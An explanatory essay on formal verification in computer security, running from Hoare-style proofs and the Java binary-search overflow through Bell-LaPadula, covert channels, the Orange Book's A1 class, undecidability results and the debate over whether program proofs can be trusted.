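# Formal verification as a guarantee of safe and secure software, and its limits

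## What does it mean to prove that software is secure?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical logic to prove that a computer system has a stated property, usually with a program checking each step of the proof. Computer security researchers took it up around 1970, hoping to build systems that nobody could break into, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft software, cryptography and cloud services. In most engineering, designers accept that a part such as a reactor valve will sometimes fail, and they estimate how often. A proof looks much stronger because it is a statement about everything the system can do, with no failure rate.

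Proving that software is secure requires four things. The *specification* states precisely what the system must or must never do. The *system model* describes mathematically the program, the machine it runs on and its surroundings. The *proof* is a chain of logical steps from the model to the specification, and the *checker* is a program that confirms that each step follows a rule of logic. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* frames the question as whether any input that meets certain assumptions about the environment can make the code violate its specification.

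A security specification might be an access rule, such as the one in Klein's *Operating System Verification* that a user may never access a resource unless the policy allows it. In logic, this means that for every user U and resource R, if the pair (U, R) is in the set *access*, then it is also in the set *policy*. Somebody has to decide what counts as access and what the policy should permit, and a proof of the formula shows that the software is secure only in the sense those decisions define.

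### Proving one line of code

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. A list of a billion entries takes about 30 looks. The program keeps two positions, `low` and `high`, which bracket the part of the list still in play, and at each step it computes a midpoint, rounding down to a whole number:

`mid := (low + high) / 2`

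If `mid` falls outside the bracket, the program searches in the wrong place, so a sensible specification for this line is that `mid` always stays inside the bracket.

The usual notation dates from 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed a statement in three parts that programmers now call a Hoare triple. It consists of a condition before, a piece of program, and a condition after:

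{0 ≤ low ≤ high} mid := (low + high) / 2 {low ≤ mid ≤ high}

This means that if the left-hand condition is true when the line starts, and the line finishes, then the right-hand condition is true afterwards.

Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards. Whatever is to be true of `mid` afterwards must be true beforehand of the expression that `mid` is about to receive. So replace `mid` in the right-hand condition with that expression:

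low ≤ (low + high) / 2 ≤ high

It remains to derive this from 0 ≤ low ≤ high. Adding `low` to both sides of low ≤ high gives 2·low ≤ low + high, and adding `high` gives low + high ≤ 2·high. Halving all three quantities and rounding down preserves their order, and the two outer quantities halve exactly, so the inequality holds. Hoare's "rule of consequence" allows the condition 0 ≤ low ≤ high to replace any condition it implies, which completes the proof.

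Proving the whole search correct also requires a loop invariant, a property that is true when the loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves. Here it could be "if the value is in the list, it lies between `low` and `high`". Meyer explains in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* that this is mathematical induction applied to a program. If an arbitrary pass preserves the invariant, then any number of passes will too. A separate argument has to show that the loop stops.

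A tester would instead pick values for `low` and `high`, run the line, and check `mid`. With 32-bit integers there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ permitted pairs, and a machine trying a billion of them every second would need 73 years. Meyer points out that one failing test proves the program is wrong, while a million passing tests leave open whether it is right. The argument above uses only low ≤ high, so it covers every permitted pair, including those nobody would think to try.

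### The same line in Java

Java stores an ordinary integer in 32 bits, so the largest value is 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps round to the negative end of the range. The values low = 1,500,000,000 and high = 2,000,000,000 satisfy the left-hand condition, but their sum, 3,500,000,000, does not fit. Wrapping subtracts 2³² = 4,294,967,296, which leaves −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, so the computed midpoint of two positive numbers is negative and the triple is false.

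The proof contains no mistake, but its system model is wrong because it assumes mathematical integers, which have no maximum value, while Java's integers have one.

The fix is to write `mid := low + (high − low) / 2`. In the example, the difference is 500,000,000, half of it is 250,000,000, and `mid` is 1,750,000,000. In general, neither `high − low` nor the sum of `low` and half that difference exceeds `high`, so every intermediate result fits in 32 bits and the argument about ordinary integers also holds on the machine.

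In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) described how this bug was in Java's standard library for about nine years, in code he had written, before it broke somebody's program. The same bug was in *Programming Pearls*, a textbook in which Jon Bentley proved the search correct and then tested it. The bug appears only when a list has about a billion entries or more. Lists that long were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book but common at Google by 2006. One fix that Bloch proposed for C was itself faulty, as a reader pointed out in 2008, because it relied on an overflowing addition whose result the C standard leaves undefined.

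Bloch reasonably concluded that a program needs testing as well as proof, but testing had missed the bug too. Testers had searched only the lists they had, which were too short to cause an overflow. About half of all permitted index pairs overflow, so testing pairs drawn at random from the full range would have exposed the bug within a few tries.

Nor did the bug reveal a limit that the inventors of program proof had overlooked. Bentley had called the proof "unfinished by some standards", as Meyer notes, and named word overflow as something it left out. Hoare's 1969 paper already listed three ways a machine might treat a sum that is too large:

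- The program never completes the operation. The midpoint triple then holds, but for an empty reason, since it promises something only if the line finishes.
- The result sticks at the largest value. In the example `mid` becomes 1,073,741,823, which is below `low`, and the triple fails.
- The result wraps round, as in Java, and the triple fails.

Hoare added that a proof made under one of these assumptions need not hold on a machine that follows another.

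Modern tools can close the gap if the user turns on the right check. Gobra, a verifier for Go, does not check for overflow by default. According to Gobra's *Overflow Checking*, the tool flags the midpoint line when the check is on. For a list slightly too long for 32-bit integers, it reports an error if the user selects 32-bit integers and accepts the same program if the user selects 64-bit ones.

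### Three ways of getting a proof

Hardly anyone verifies a large program with pencil and paper. There are three main methods, and Klein describes the trade-off among them: the more a logic can express, the less a machine can prove in it without help.

In **interactive proof**, a person writes the argument in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, and the machine checks it and fills in routine steps. The logics of these assistants can express almost anything that mathematics can, so a single proof could cover the repaired midpoint for integers of every width. Writing such proofs takes skilled human labour. Researchers used this method to verify seL4, the best-known verified operating-system kernel.

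**Model checking** explores every state that a simplified, finite model can reach. If integers are shrunk to four bits, running from −8 to 7, only 36 pairs satisfy 0 ≤ low ≤ high, and a model checker can try them all. It would soon reach low = 3 and high = 5, whose sum of 8 wraps to −8 and gives a midpoint of −4. Once the model exists, checking it takes little human effort, and a failure comes with a concrete example. But the result applies to the model, so a clean result at four bits would not by itself prove the program correct at 32 bits, and an error may come from the simplification rather than from the program. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, describe how engineers at Amazon's cloud business used the method on a redesign of the storage service S3 and removed several bugs before building it. Since a correct design can still be implemented incorrectly, the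 company later built a tool that compares logs from running systems with the model.

**Automatic solvers** turn the question into a logical formula and search for values that make it false. Erkok, in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, gave one the midpoint line. It returned low = 1,073,741,832 and high = 1,107,296,257, a pair that causes an overflow. For the repaired line, it proved that the result equals the true average for every permitted 32-bit pair. This is close to the ideal, because the solver covers every case and nobody has to write a proof. It works because the question fits a restricted logic. No tool can automatically settle every question about every program, a limit called undecidability. Solvers can also be fragile on larger programs. According to Lean (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the solver Z3, started Lean in 2013 after finding that minor edits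 to code broke proofs of whole programs.

### What a proof takes on trust

All three methods depend on things that nobody has proved correct, which together are called the *trusted base*. For the midpoint line, it includes the specification, the description of Java's arithmetic, the compiler that translates the program for the processor, the processor itself and the checker. Hoare expected that people would eventually prove the compiler and the hardware correct too, leaving only the reliability of the electronics to be trusted. Research projects have built stacks verified in this way. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) reports that most applications instead rely on testing and on many other people using the same platform.

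Designers of proof assistants keep the program's core small. This core, called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system kernel), checks every step of a proof. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside Lean's kernel as "untrusted search", whether it comes from a person, an automated procedure or a language model. The kernel should reject a bad argument from any of them. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, is about 400 lines long.

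Klein's view that the correctness of checked proofs was essentially a solved problem, written before anyone had finished verifying an operating-system kernel, now looks too confident. In the notes to its release of 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) disclosed a bug in its proof-checking kernel that let a malicious program get a proof of "False" accepted. Any statement follows from False, including the broken midpoint triple for Java. In September Lean (2026) fixed three more such flaws, which AI-driven adversarial testing had found. Exploiting the July bug took deliberate trickery, so it casts little doubt on proofs written in good faith. Running a proof through several independently written kernels also helps, because they seldom share the same bug. For honest users, Rushby still seems right to have ranked flaws in the checker as the least of the worries, behind specifications that do not mean what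 their authors think and parts of the system that the proof leaves out.

An experiment from April 2026 shows that software with a correctness proof can still have bugs in the code the proof doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes set an AI agent to attack a file-compression library written in Lean. A checked theorem showed that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. After 105 million runs on generated inputs, the agent had found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find a crash in the part that reads archive headers, which had no proofs. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which supports every Lean program and is part of the trusted base. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the size a program requests. For a request near the 64-bit maximum, the sum overflows, as in the midpoint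 bug, and wraps round to a tiny number. The program then reads a large amount of data into a buffer of about 23 bytes.

### Accidents, opponents and perfection

A 156-byte archive file with an absurd declared size can trigger that error. Such a file would hardly ever turn up by accident, which is reassuring about *safety*, meaning protection against accidental harm, but less so about *security*, meaning protection against an opponent who searches for the worst input.

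Rushby explains that a software fault causes a failure every time the right circumstances arise, so the failure rate is the chance of meeting those circumstances. A binary search over a phone's contacts will never meet a billion entries, so a safety engineer can reasonably leave its faulty midpoint calculation alone. But an opponent who controls the input will supply the bad case on purpose, so the chance of meeting it by accident is no longer informative. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) credits hackers with getting the software industry interested in verification, because they exploit flaws that no reasonable testing would remove. A proof suits this situation because it covers the worst input. Firecracker isolates customers' virtual machines from the computer that hosts them, and Brooker and Desai report a proof that key properties of this boundary hold whatever the customer's software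 attempts. An opponent can still attack the proof's assumptions, and Rushby notes that professional penetration testers deliberately target them.

Even when every assumption holds, *correctness* means only that a program meets its specification. The line `mid := low` satisfies the midpoint triple. A search built on it still gives right answers, but it moves through the list one entry at a time and may have to check a billion entries instead of 30. Rushby uses *perfection* for the stronger property that software will never fail in use, however long it runs, which includes a judgement that the requirements were the right ones. A program can also be perfect without being correct. On a device too small to hold a billion entries, the overflowing midpoint will never cause a failure, even though it is incorrect for Java's integers in general.

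Rushby considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, and proving that the software meets those requirements does not correct them. An assessor who will not call a program perfect can still estimate the probability that it is imperfect.

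## Why did computer security turn to mathematical proof, and how did certification fare?

In the 1960s, computers began to serve several people at once, and opponents who search for the worst input became a practical worry. Until then, an operator ran users' punched cards one job at a time, and an owner could protect secrets by locking the computer room. Under time-sharing, people work at separate terminals while the machine switches rapidly among their programs, which are all in its main memory together. By 1963 a machine at MIT could serve 24 users this way. Only the operating system kept one user's program away from another user's data.

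Early operating systems were bad at security. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls starting work in 1965 on a time-sharing computer in Santa Monica. He and some colleagues got tired of waiting for space on its storage drums, so they wrote a small program that took over the operating system, repacked everyone else's programs and made room for their own. When it failed to finish within its time slot, the system crashed. They meant no harm and didn't spy on anyone, but the hardware would not have stopped them if they had tried.

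*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the military concern with computer security to a 1967 conference session, where Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, introduced Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA). Peters told the audience that user programs "must be considered to be hostile". Several products on the market stopped a program from overwriting another program's memory but let it read that memory, so they could not protect secrets. Peters wanted the most privileged code certified as free of errors for all possible inputs and timing. He hoped to achieve this by keeping that code small and testing it well, and he thought a properly designed system would cost perhaps 10 percent more than a minimally acceptable one.

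Ware then led a Defense Department task force that reported in 1970. It proposed that the computer label users and files with the levels already used for paper documents (unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret) and refuse to show anyone a file above their clearance. It also concluded that the technology of the day could not protect classified files on a machine that served people without clearances. Lipner explains in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* why this conclusion was unwelcome. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly flew unclassified cargo and passenger missions, but occasionally had to use the same aircraft and crews for classified ones, and it wanted to plan both on one computer.

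### Why patching could not show security

Agencies and manufacturers tested their systems with "tiger teams", specialists who tried to break in. The teams seem to have always succeeded. Owners then patched the holes and invited another team, which, according to Schaefer, usually got in within a couple of weeks, often through a completely different kind of flaw. The patches introduced new flaws, and teams learned to attack the patches first. In 1972 and 1973, a team took full control of IBM's VM/370, a small and well-structured system. Many of the weaknesses the team used came from the design of IBM's hardware, which the software reproduced.

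Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a recent doctorate in computer science, concluded that this cycle could never show that a system was secure. A team might fail to break in because the system was sound or because the team lacked skill or imagination. Instead of what he called a "game of wits with an attacker," Schell wanted a mathematical model of security and a check that the system followed it, so that an evaluator would not need to imagine every attack.

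In 1972 Schell commissioned a study from a panel under James Anderson, a computer consultant. The panel estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it could not safely mix users of different clearances on one machine, and it proposed an $8 million research programme. Its main technical idea, which came from Schell, was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The panel set three requirements:

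- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The software that does this checking is the *security kernel*. It sits directly on the hardware, beneath the rest of the operating system. Schaefer recalls researchers repeatedly saying that if trustworthy people wrote the kernel, the enemy could write everything else. MITRE, a research contractor, built a demonstration kernel of about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. This kernel looked small enough to prove correct, and the Anderson panel named program proving as one way to show that a kernel matched its model.

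The third requirement turned out to be slightly wrong. Some companies followed the fashion for small modules by splitting long programs into short pieces that called one another, which made the programs harder to follow. Schaefer and his colleagues later asked for a mechanism simple enough to analyse, whatever its length.

### No read up, no write down

A proof also needs a specification, and nobody had yet written down precisely what a secure computer was. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, offered a general model of a computer with exact definitions of "security" and "compromise", and they developed it at MITRE over the next three years. Their model has *subjects*, which are users and the programs running for them, and *objects*, such as files. Each has a security level. A state of the system records who currently has access to what, who has permission for what, and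 everyone's levels. The state counts as secure if it has three properties:

- **Simple security, or "no read up".** If subject *s* can read object *o*, then level(*s*) ≥ level(*o*).
- **The \*-property (pronounced "star property"), or "no write down".** If *s* can read object *o₁* and at the same time write to object *o₂*, then level(*o₂*) ≥ level(*o₁*).
- **Discretionary security.** Every current access appears in a table of permissions, which records who needs to see what.

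Here ≥ means "at least as high as, and covering the same special categories". Some pairs of levels can't be ranked this way. For example, if an officer has top-secret clearance but no clearance for nuclear weapons information, neither the officer's level nor the level of a secret file about warheads is ≥ the other.

The first and third rules carry over from paper documents. The second has no equivalent there, because offices trust a cleared person not to copy secrets into an unclassified letter. Programs can't be trusted in the same way. Suppose an officer with a secret clearance runs a text editor supplied by a spy. The editor works normally but contains a *Trojan horse*, hidden code that copies whatever the officer opens into an unclassified file. The officer is cleared to read the secret document, so the editor may read it too. Without a rule against writing down, the editor may also write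 to the unclassified file. The spy, who has no clearance, can later open that file and learn the secret without anyone having read a file above their level.

The \*-property blocks the copy. While the editor has the secret document open for reading, the kernel denies it write access to anything below secret. The kernel does not have to detect the Trojan horse or inspect the editor. This makes the approach very attractive, because the guarantee covers programs that nobody has checked, including those an enemy wrote.

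### What the Basic Security Theorem proves

Bell and LaPadula also stated what they called the Basic Security Theorem. A system that starts in a secure state can reach only secure states if every step meets two conditions. The step must not grant an access that breaks a rule, and it must not keep an old access that breaks a rule once levels or permissions have changed. The argument is by induction, as with a loop invariant. A step from a secure state could lead to an insecure one only by adding a bad access or keeping one that had turned bad, and the conditions rule out both.

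This helped kernel developers because they could check each operation once instead of tracing every possible history. In 1979, Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel which followed such a model was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never thought of.

McLean's 1985 paper, *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, showed how little the theorem supports that kind of confidence. He reversed the \*-property, so that a program could write only to objects at or below its own level. This allows what the original forbids, since a program could now write secrets to unclassified files, and McLean gave the *Washington Post* as an example. He then proved the Basic Security Theorem for the reversed model by the same steps. The theorem holds for almost any definition of a secure state, so it is no evidence that a particular definition is a good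 one.

McLean (1987) argued again that developers' confidence in the theorem was misplaced. His best-known example is System Z, which responds to any request by lowering every file to the lowest level and giving everyone permission to do everything. Because all files are then at the lowest level, nobody can read above their own level or write to a lower one, and the table of permissions allows every access. Each state therefore meets all three conditions and the theorem applies, even though the spy can read everything.

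Bell (1988), in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, replied that McLean had misunderstood what kind of thing the model was. He compared it to Newton's theory of gravitation, which leaves out a great deal but is still a good tool for the problem it addresses. The model defined three aspects of security and had never been presented as covering the rest. Bell added that mass declassification is not always wrong. Designers can represent the operation in the model or exclude it with the principle of *tranquility*, which restricts changes to security levels and was already in the early documents.

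Bell's answer defends the model, since a rule that fixes levels does exclude System Z, but it does not support what Schell had built on the theorem. A designer who left the rule out would find no error in the proof, just as the useless line `mid := low` still satisfies the midpoint triple. Real organisations also cannot ban changes of level altogether, because they declassify documents, and somebody has to decide which changes are legitimate. McLean acknowledged that Bell and LaPadula themselves seem to have wanted only to show that induction works for security; others read too much into the theorem.

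### The print spooler and the file lock

Engineers who tried to build real systems on the model had trouble with printing. A *print spooler* collects documents from users and queues them for printing. On a machine with several levels of secrecy, it has to read top-secret documents, so it must run at top secret. It must also put unclassified documents in the queue for an ordinary printer, which counts as writing down, and the \*-property forbids that. Unless the owner pays for a separate printing path at each level, the kernel has to exempt the spooler from the rule.

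Bell and LaPadula called such exempt programs *trusted subjects*. Backup programs and network interfaces needed exemptions too. Each exemption gives up the kernel's main benefit, since a Trojan horse in the spooler can write secrets anywhere. The developers then have to prove that each exempt program never mixes levels, even under attack. Lipner reports that critics considered systems without exceptions unusable but thought the exceptions undermined the model's soundness. Electronic mail fit the model particularly badly, and in a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military messages, a system based on the model proved almost unusable.

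The other problem was that programs can communicate without reading or writing any object in the model. In 1973 Butler Lampson, a researcher at Xerox, introduced the term *covert channel* for this. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of a file lock, which most systems use to stop one program from changing a file while another is reading it. Suppose a Trojan horse running at the top secret level and a spy's program with no clearance can both open the same unclassified file.

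The Trojan horse opens the file for reading to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0. At agreed moments the spy's program tries to write to the file, recording a 1 if the system refuses and a 0 if the write succeeds. The Trojan horse has only read an unclassified file, which any top-secret program may do, and it has written nothing, so both of the model's main rules hold.

Other channels use timing. One program can keep the processor busy until a chosen moment, and another can note when it gets its turn. These channels are usually slow and noisy, but secrets can be short. At ten bits a second, a 56-bit encryption key, the standard length in the late 1970s, leaks in under six seconds. Side channels in modern processors also exploit timing, but they don't need a cooperating program on the inside.

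Designers could close some covert channels by giving each security level its own copy of a resource, but this made the system much slower. Schaefer explains that they could not close them all, because any shared machine needs a process to divide up memory and processor time, and Trojan horses can always use that process to signal, even when it meets its specification exactly. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible protection system, whether it is safe. The team that built a security kernel for IBM's System/370 settled for reducing covert channels to "acceptable bandwidths".

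That was a considerable retreat. MacKenzie and Pottinger contrast computer security with the NSA's older work of making codes. Code-makers had always accepted a tiny probability that an enemy would break a code, whereas computer security specialists had wanted systems that were provably impenetrable. Now they too were negotiating over a number. Schaefer remembers that at about this time researchers stopped calling their systems "secure" and started calling them "trusted".

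### How far the early proofs got

SRI, a research institute in California, began the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973. Its researchers wanted to verify a whole operating system rather than just a kernel, because a kernel ties its owner to one security policy. They wrote a 400-page formal specification and did a good deal of work on showing that it satisfied their security model, but only some work on the program itself. In their 1980 report, they suggested that PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system".

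A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) took the opposite approach and set out to verify the lowest-level code, in a kernel it wrote to let the Unix system run securely on a small computer. The group verified 35 to 40 percent of the kernel and never finished. Its members said they could have verified the rest with enough resources, but nobody tested that claim on their kernel.

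Autodin II was meant to be a working military network. In 1976 the Defense Department chose a team that promised a verified security kernel over one that proposed adding encryption to an existing design. The request for bids had not properly defined "kernel" or the verification it demanded, and the parties ended up in court over the meaning of "formal specification". The network received its security certification two and a half years late, but in 1982 the department cancelled it and went back to encryption.

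One early project that did finish was the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of a little over 4,000 lines. Its developers verified the code with a tool called Gypsy, at a rate of two to six lines per working day. At that speed, one specialist would need roughly seven to twenty years to verify a kernel of 10,000 lines. In the early 1980s, probably fewer than 200 people in the world could do this work.

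### The Orange Book and class A1

In the late 1970s Steve Walker, the Pentagon official in charge of computer security, changed the government's approach. The government would publish criteria, invite manufacturers to submit their ordinary products, and rate them free of charge, instead of paying contractors to build secure systems. A new centre inside the NSA rated the products. In 1983 it published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover.

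The ratings ran from D, for products that failed, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Systems in the C classes let users control who saw their own files. From B1 upwards, a system had to label information and enforce the no-read-up and no-write-down rules regardless of what users wanted. Schell, by then the centre's deputy director, insisted on a single scale. He argued that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase and should not have to compare technical features.

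Class A1 required a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification of the system's top-level design, and a demonstration, using an approved verification tool, that the specification was consistent with the model. It did not require a proof that the program met the specification. Early drafts included a higher class, A2, that would have required one, but the drafters removed it in January 1983 because there was not yet a practical way to meet that requirement.

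Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, thought this indefensible. They wrote in 1985 that a program with a verified design is "unworthy of trust" until someone shows that the program follows the design. They particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another wrote the specification and checked the specification for security, a practice they called a "travesty of mathematical proof".

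Peter Neumann, who had worked on PSOS, disagreed. He said that proofs about code are irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that the quickest benefit comes from finding out that a design is bad. He added that by the time anyone has verified a system from the hardware up, its manufacturer has moved on three or four versions.

Early experience bore out Boyer and Moore's fear. At the System Development Corporation, which worked on Autodin II, specification and code "were in a race to finish, and code won". Programmers changed the code without updating the design documents, and the formal team ended up deriving its specification from the finished program. A proof about such a specification applies to the program only if the derivation was accurate. The company did better with Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, where it taught the programmers the formal notation and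 made the formal team review the code. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. The proof still covered only the design, so people had to check the code against it by careful reading.

### Why hardly anyone bought an A1 system

The first product to earn an A1 rating was Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor, or SCOMP, in 1985. Benzel (1984), in *Analysis of a kernel verification*, called it the first commercially available operating system with formal verification. Its kernel had about 10,000 lines, making it much larger than the 1,000-instruction demonstration kernel of the early 1970s. The kernel was supposed to be the complete security perimeter, but another 10,000 or so lines of trusted software lay outside it, about half the code that users had to trust. The verification tools were slow and could not process the whole specification, so a lot of tedious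 analysis had to be done by hand.

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When it planned a successor, the company dropped the formal work after its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, the class below, which required no formal verification.

In 1981 the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began developing a security kernel for its popular VAX computers. To guard against sabotage, it kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory. The finished kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements. The team was confident of an A1 rating, though it never completed the formal specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines. By the time full field trials with customers began in late 1989, the hardware was old and slow, many customers had moved from shared machines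 to workstations, and the product could not connect to Ethernet, the common type of office network. DEC cancelled it in 1990. Lipner, the manager who made that decision, said the market would never have repaid the cost of fixing these problems.

Manufacturers also had to get through the evaluation. Schaefer found that even the drafters, who had thought their wording precise, disagreed about what it meant. Settling one question of interpretation could take from weeks to years, and each answer tended to add a new requirement. Some manufacturers abandoned products because the hardware had become obsolete while they waited. Products that passed were several releases behind the version on sale. Export controls made it hard to sell products in the highest classes, even to allies.

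Buyers did little to help certification. One procurement officer refused to let the Air Force require class B2, arguing that the requirement was anticompetitive because only one product had the rating. Other buyers demanded A1 for closed systems on which B1 would have been enough. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to their records than about leaks, and had no use for military classifications. Schaefer admits that the centre could not persuade most of its own senior managers to use the products it had rated.

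By Lipner's count, evaluators completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, some of them of successive versions of the same product. Four were at A1 and 60 were at C2 or B1. Lipner judges that the programme's costs outweighed its benefits, and says it led researchers into unproductive work, including formal models of the military rules. Schaefer still defends the system of classes and blames imprecise wording and slow evaluations for the programme's problems. Honeywell's estimate supports Lipner on demand, because the company had already passed an A1 evaluation and knew what it involved. By that estimate, even a quick evaluation would have brought Honeywell at most 5 percent more customers to pay for the proof.

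The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book in 1999. Unlike the Orange Book, it treats a product's security features separately from the strength of the evidence that they work. European evaluators had pressed for this separation, partly because it lets a manufacturer seek the strongest evidence for a small, simple device, where proof is most practical. Schaefer dislikes the result because he thinks it leaves buyers with a huge number of slightly different profiles to compare.

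EAL7, the highest of the scheme's seven standard assurance levels, is still titled "formally verified design and tested" in the 2022 edition. It requires a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification of the product's interfaces and a formal high-level design, with proofs that connect them. For the code, it requires a complete mapping to the design and extensive independent testing. A developer can therefore reach EAL7 without the kind of code proof that A2 would have required and that the developers of seL4 completed in 2009.

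Most evaluations no longer use proof. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and it became clear that certified products withstood attack no better than uncertified ones. Those certificates were mostly for the lower levels, where evaluators reviewed large volumes of design documents instead of proofs, so the poor results are evidence against document review rather than against proof. The countries in the scheme nevertheless narrowed what evaluators examine. In 2014 the American authorities announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, brought too little security to justify its cost, and that they would test specific features instead.

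## Can any program be proved correct with certainty?

Slow evaluations and a shortage of customers were the main problems for the certified systems of the 1980s. Some critics thought the project was mistaken in principle and would have failed with any budget. Their oldest argument comes from logic, and people often think it rules out more than it does.

### What undecidability rules out

The argument starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing's work in 1936 introduced. Suppose there were a *decider*, a program that takes the text of any program and an input, and always determines correctly whether that program will eventually stop on that input. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of a program, uses the decider to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. D loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the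 answer is "loops". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the decider predicted. This contradicts the assumption that the decider is always correct, so nobody can write one.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost any question about a program's behaviour. *Rice's theorem* concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "always finds the value if it is in the list", not properties of its text, such as its length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

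Suppose a vendor offers a tool that decides whether any given program searches sorted lists correctly. Anyone could then find out whether a program P stops on an input x by running the tool on a new program Q. Q runs P on x, discards the output, and then performs the repaired binary search on whatever list the user supplies. Q is a correct search program if P stops, but it never reaches the search if P runs forever. The tool would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. The same construction works for any property that a program stuck in an endless loop lacks. For properties that such a program has, such as never printing the password, Q can be changed to violate the property after P stops. If Q ends by printing the password, for example, then finding Q unsafe means that P stops.

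*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves a version of this result for access control. It models access as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and a set of rights in each cell. If certain rights are already in the table, a command can add or remove others, or create and delete rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that lacked it. The proof, outlined in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005), makes the table imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a row, rights stand for the symbols and the machine's current state, and each command carries out one step of the computation. The right in question appears only if the machine stops, so an algorithm that could predict every leak could also solve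 the halting problem.

Both results are about a single algorithm that must give the right answer in every case. They don't prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct, as the midpoint proof did in a few lines of algebra. Finding a proof may take ingenuity, but checking one only requires comparing each of its finitely many steps with the rules.

A tool can also avoid the theorem's limits by not deciding every case. Java's compiler, for example, rejects any program that might read a variable before setting it. Suppose a program sets `x` only if `n == n`, where `n` is a whole number, and then reads `x`. The condition is always true, so the program is harmless, but the compiler still rejects it. Programmers accept this because the fix is easy.

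Designers can also avoid the hard cases. For example, a program certainly stops if every loop has a fixed upper limit. In access control, Harrison and colleagues found restricted systems in which an algorithm can decide safety. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year for which safety can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

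Some correct programs can't be proved correct in a given logic. For example, a program could check every possible Lean proof, shortest first, and crash if it finds a valid proof of False. If Lean's logic is consistent, the program never crashes. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so nobody could use Lean to prove that the program never crashes. This is a real limit on certainty, though hardly anyone needs such a program in safety-critical software.

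### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, asked why anyone believes a theorem. They quoted an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and pointed out that many turn out to be wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before somebody found the flaw. Other mathematicians catch such errors by listening to the proof in a colleague's office, refereeing it, restating it in their own terms, generalising it, and using the theorem in other fields. If the proof survives all this, they come to trust it, usually without anyone having written out a formal derivation.

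Program proofs get none of this treatment. De Millo and colleagues described them as long and shallow, with dozens of pages for even a small program, and predicted that "Nobody is ever going to read it." They also argued that people could not build on one another's proofs, because changing one line of a program might invalidate the whole proof.

De Millo and colleagues also considered having a machine check proofs. In their example, a programmer submits a 300-line program and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". They thought that trusting this message would be blind faith and would tempt designers to remove safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, had already left out special provisions for errors because they expected none to occur. De Millo and colleagues thought that, in practice, no real program would ever get this message.

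Some readers welcomed this. In *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979), a manager in business computing, was grateful for the article's explanation of why he need not look for proofs of his programs. He said it was the first article he had enjoyed in the journal since joining its society in 1973. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on proofs of concurrent programs, objects in a comment on his own *Letter to the Editor* that the article offered a choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a fantasy that only the most naive verifiers believed in. He concedes that there were quite a few of them.

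The critics described mathematics well, but they overrated reading as a way to catch errors. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's paper is among the best-known in computer security, and Lipton himself worked on the same problem. Decades later, Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the paper that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported. One was a false assumption in a proof about a restricted class of systems. Machines are better than referees at the tedious work of checking every step of a proof.

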